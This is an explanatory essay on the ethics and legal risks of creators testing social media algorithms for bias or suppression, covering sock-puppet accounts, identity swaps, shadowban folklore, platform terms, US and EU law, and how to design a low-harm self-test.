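The women who changed only their hidden gender setting on LinkedIn gave the company false information, but their readers saw nothing different. Those who changed their names and photos also misled readers, some of whom may have been deciding whose advice to take or whom to hire. A creator who uses a second account only to search for a post affects almost nobody, but one who uses it to comment and make friends deceives everyone they talk to. Even an honest test post takes up viewers' time and a place in the feed that another creator's post could have had.

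The case for deception is that the harm is usually small and outsiders have few other ways to learn how a platform treats people. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Access* (2025) reports that platforms are restricting researchers' access and that tools such as CrowdTangle, which let outsiders follow public posts on a large scale, have disappeared. Researchers also use deception, and the test with fictitious job seekers on Chinese job boards would not have worked if the boards had known about them.

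One objection to these tests is that viewers have not agreed to take part and may not benefit. There is also often another way to answer a particular question, despite claims to the contrary. For example, a creator who suspects that LinkedIn favours assertive writing can test that under their own name.

US federal rules on research with human participants offer a useful standard, although they don't normally bind creators testing their own accounts. An ethics board can waive consent only if the risk is minimal, the study could not practicably be done without the waiver, and the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Researchers must also inform people afterwards where appropriate. A hidden profile setting would probably meet this standard, but a false identity that gives medical advice or exchanges private messages would not.

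Even a small deception is hard to justify if the test could not have shown whether the algorithm is biased, as when a creator changes their name and photo for a single day.

### Posing as another gender or race

A woman who tests for bias against women by presenting herself as a man is hiding one of her own traits. A sound test may reveal an unfairness that others have denied. But when the swap appears to work, it easily becomes advice to hide the trait, which is useless to people who can't.

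One of Williams and colleagues' participants imagined what her profile would be like if it didn't reveal that she was Black, and mentioned a creator who shows only gloved hands. The researchers reject this as a solution, writing that people should not have to dim their Blackness to escape injustice online. Someone who writes on LinkedIn can change a profile in a minute, but most of the participants couldn't hide their race, because someone who posts videos about her hair or workouts has to appear in them. Partial disguises also take time and money. One participant believed her videos did better when she wore a wig or straight hair than when she wore braids.

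Taking on a trait of a disadvantaged group is harder to defend. A white creator who poses as Black for a week keeps the same followers and posting history, so the result is weak evidence of how a platform treats Black creators. The creator might also use stereotypes to be convincing, and could attract followers or sponsors who wanted to support a Black creator.

Some methods involve less deception. A creator can remove a trait from a profile without claiming a different one, as Yvonne Jackson did with her ethnicity on LinkedIn. Creators of different races can also publish the same post from their own accounts without pretending to be someone else, but this takes many more people because their accounts will differ in other ways.

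### Warning early or waiting for proof

Benjamin Guinaudeau and colleagues concluded that an outage was a likelier explanation than censorship for TikTok's missing views in January 2026. They also warned in Good Authority against accusations based on a few anecdotes. A company that will be accused of trying to please the government even when it isn't may decide that it might as well do so and enjoy the benefits. They call this the "Suspect's Dividend", the inverse of the liar's dividend, the advantage dishonest people gain when the public knows evidence can be faked.

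Suppose the public accuses a platform of political suppression 90% of the time when it is guilty and 10% of the time when it is innocent. Suppressing posts then raises the risk of an accusation by 80 percentage points. If people become so suspicious that they accuse an innocent platform 80% of the time, suppression raises the risk by only 10 points, and the company has much less reason to avoid it.

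One argument against waiting for proof is that it favours whoever holds the data. In January, TikTok had the internal records, while creators had only their own view counts. Guinaudeau and colleagues say the data TikTok makes available is not enough for a more detailed analysis, and they want platforms to let outside researchers study their recommenders. Creators who wait for conclusive evidence may not get it until after the election or protest their posts were about, if they get it at all.

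The same example supports this reply. If everyone waited for proof, the public might accuse a guilty platform only 12% of the time and an innocent one 2% of the time, so suppression would again add just 10 points to the chance of being accused. A company has a strong reason to behave well only if accusations depend on what it does, and both careless accusations and silence weaken that reason. Besides accusations, a company may face fines, leaks or objections from its own staff. Guinaudeau and colleagues present the Suspect's Dividend as a possibility they have not observed.

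Creators can give an early warning without making an accusation. For example, a creator could post, "My last four videos about ICE have had no views for six hours. Are cooking videos getting any?" The replies would have provided the comparison that pointed to an outage. Creators who post "TikTok is censoring us" mostly attract people with the same complaint.

### When a false theory causes the silence

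Jackie, an Asian woman who posts dance videos, told Duffy and Meisner that someone had advised her not to use the hashtag "AsianWomen" because platforms often shadowbanned it. If that was false, everyone who followed the advice needlessly made Asian women harder to find. Some of Williams and colleagues' participants also avoided hashtags that mentioned Blackness, while others used them to reach Black viewers.

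Such precautions can also harm viewers. Another of Duffy and Meisner's interviewees stopped using automatic captions in case TikTok searched them for keywords. This would have left deaf viewers without captions even if TikTok was not searching for keywords.

Creators sometimes draw opposite conclusions about whether to take breaks from posting. One participant in Kojah and colleagues' study stopped posting for two to four days whenever they suspected a shadowban, because breaks seemed to have shortened earlier shadowbans. Christian Barnes came to fear breaks because his views had fallen after one. Either might be right about their own account, but random changes in views could have led to both beliefs.

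Acting on a false theory can also produce what looks like evidence for it. A participant in the same study pointed out that toned-down posts naturally get fewer likes because they attract less attention. A creator who mistakes that drop for more suppression may tone down the next post further.

Precautions are still reasonable when they take little effort and the possible loss is large. One creator asked of her own, "Do these tactics work or are they just superstitious?" She used them anyway because she had heard they made a platform less likely to delete her account. Weak evidence may be enough to justify misspelling a word, but giving up a subject, as Greg largely did, is a much bigger sacrifice and calls for better evidence.

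### People who become evidence

Creators often support a complaint with screenshots of other people's accounts. If a trans creator published the names of five other trans people whose views had fallen, for example, the list would give hostile viewers more targets. Those viewers could report the accounts and cause the restrictions that the list was meant to expose. Caroline, a trans woman whom Duffy and Meisner interviewed, said that transphobic users reported her videos. A cosplayer in Williams and colleagues' study stopped livestreaming because viewers kept falsely reporting her for nudity.

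Naming people whom a platform seems to treat better is also risky. If a woman links to men's pole-dancing videos to show that Instagram is more lenient with men, Instagram may respond by removing those videos, which would make its treatment more equal without helping her.

### Platform terms and suspension

A test can be ethical and still break a platform's terms of service. LinkedIn's user agreement, for instance, allows each person only one account, under their real name. X allows people to have several accounts but not to use them for manipulation. Many platforms also forbid scraping. Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* warns that scraping and sock puppets may be illegal, depending on the country and the platform's terms, and tells auditors to check both before they start.

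For most creators, suspension is a more likely penalty than a lawsuit. A researcher whose bot is banned from TikTok can often make another, but a suspended creator may lose their audience, archive and income. US law offers suspended creators little help. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban* reports that a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a Canadian news site's suit over its cancelled Facebook account. The court held that Meta had acted as a publisher, and that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects publishers from such claims.

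### Legal protection in the United States

Testers have long worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law with civil and criminal penalties. The Justice Department and some platforms have in the past read it as banning certain breaches of a website's terms of service, according to a white paper from Columbia University. Fear of liability led journalists and researchers to change or abandon investigations.

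The risk under this law now looks smaller. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, lifted an order that had kept Perplexity's AI agent off Amazon's website. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that when a customer gives the agent a task, the court considers the customer, not Perplexity, to be accessing Amazon's computers. This reasoning could help companies that make similar tools for creators. But the case continues, and ZwillGen notes that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service and that website owners may win on other claims, such as breach of contract.

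X made a claim of that kind in 2023 against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had scraped tweets for reports on harmful content. Courthouse News' *Judge dumps X data scraping suit against hate speech monitor* reports that the judge dismissed the suit and found that the First Amendment protected the group's work. X appealed, and Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the judges appeared sceptical and that one doubted a group could be liable for publishing true information.

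The appeal matters to anyone who publishes criticism based on collected data. Companies in the United States struggle to win defamation cases against critics. A brief described in Knight First Amendment Institute's *ACLU, Knight Institute and Digital Rights Groups Support Nonprofit in Lawsuit* argues that X should not be able to avoid that difficulty by suing over its ban on scraping.

Rub's *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For* recounts how platforms lost three claims over scraping in the same federal district in early 2024. Those decisions are encouraging for testers, but they don't create a general right to scrape. A lawsuit can be costly even for a defendant who wins. Bloomberg Law's *Media Matters' Delay in Suing X Troubles Ninth Circuit Judges* (2025) reports that X pursued defamation claims against the watchdog Media Matters in several places for 15 months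 before the group tried to move the cases to one court.

The Columbia white paper proposes a safe harbour, a law that would protect certain research and journalism about platforms as long as it respects users' privacy. Companies can also offer protection voluntarily. In HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a company promises not to sue people who test its AI systems in good faith, and exempts them from terms that would restrict their testing. The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls. A social media platform could make a similar promise to creators who tell it about their tests.

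### Legal protection in the European Union

Very large platforms that break the Digital Services Act risk fines of up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover, but the Act's rules on researchers' access to data do not permit creators to open false accounts. Those rules are also under pressure. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will support the attempt to overturn X's fine, which the European Commission imposed partly because X restricted researchers' access. In July 2026 the Commission nevertheless approved X's plan for complying with the Act, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

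The Act's duty to give reasons also covers suspensions, so creators in Europe have a better chance of learning why they lost an account. But Peers (2026) writes in *Digital Services Act* that case law has not yet clarified whether individuals can sue over breaches of the Act, although Mekić won such a claim in Amsterdam.

European data protection law also imposes duties on testers. It gives special protection to information about people's ethnicity, politics, health and sexual orientation, which groups testing for bias often need to collect.

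### Safeguards for a creator's test

Some participants in Kojah and colleagues' study suspected that platforms made the word "lesbian" less visible, and said people wrote "le$bian" for this reason. A TikTok creator could test this by using the normal spelling in half of her captions and the altered one in the rest, choosing by coin flip. She wouldn't need a false identity or a second account, and her viewers would see only videos she already planned to publish.

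Before starting, she should check TikTok's current terms and save copies of her videos and statistics, since a restored account can be missing most of its videos, as Violet's was. She should also decide how much reach she is willing to lose. If her views vary as much as in the earlier examples, she would need about 33 videos of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a halving of reach. If the normal spelling does halve reach, a creator who has always avoided it would lose a quarter of her usual views during the test, while one who has always used it would get 50% more. She can set a limit in advance, such as a drop in monthly income, and stop and report the test as unfinished if she reaches it.

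If other creators join, they should know the risks, including suspension and lost income, before they agree, and be free to leave. Eticas Foundation recommends a signed consent form, secure storage and, where possible, anonymous data. Removing usernames isn't enough to make TikTok data anonymous, because anyone could match an exact view count to a public video. Instead of exact counts, the organisers can publish the ratio of views between the two groups of videos.

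A test that requires deception should mislead as few people as possible, for no longer than a useful answer requires. The creator should not sell anything or exchange private messages under the false identity, and should explain the test publicly afterwards. Someone with no stake in the result should read the plan first, because a creator who already feels wronged may be too quick to decide that the deception is worthwhile.

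Before publishing, the creator can send TikTok the results, ask whether it restricted any of the videos, and set a deadline for a reply. Her report should mention that viewers also saw the spelling, so their reactions could have caused any difference. She should publish even if the spelling made no difference, because that result would give other creators a reason to stop writing "le$bian".
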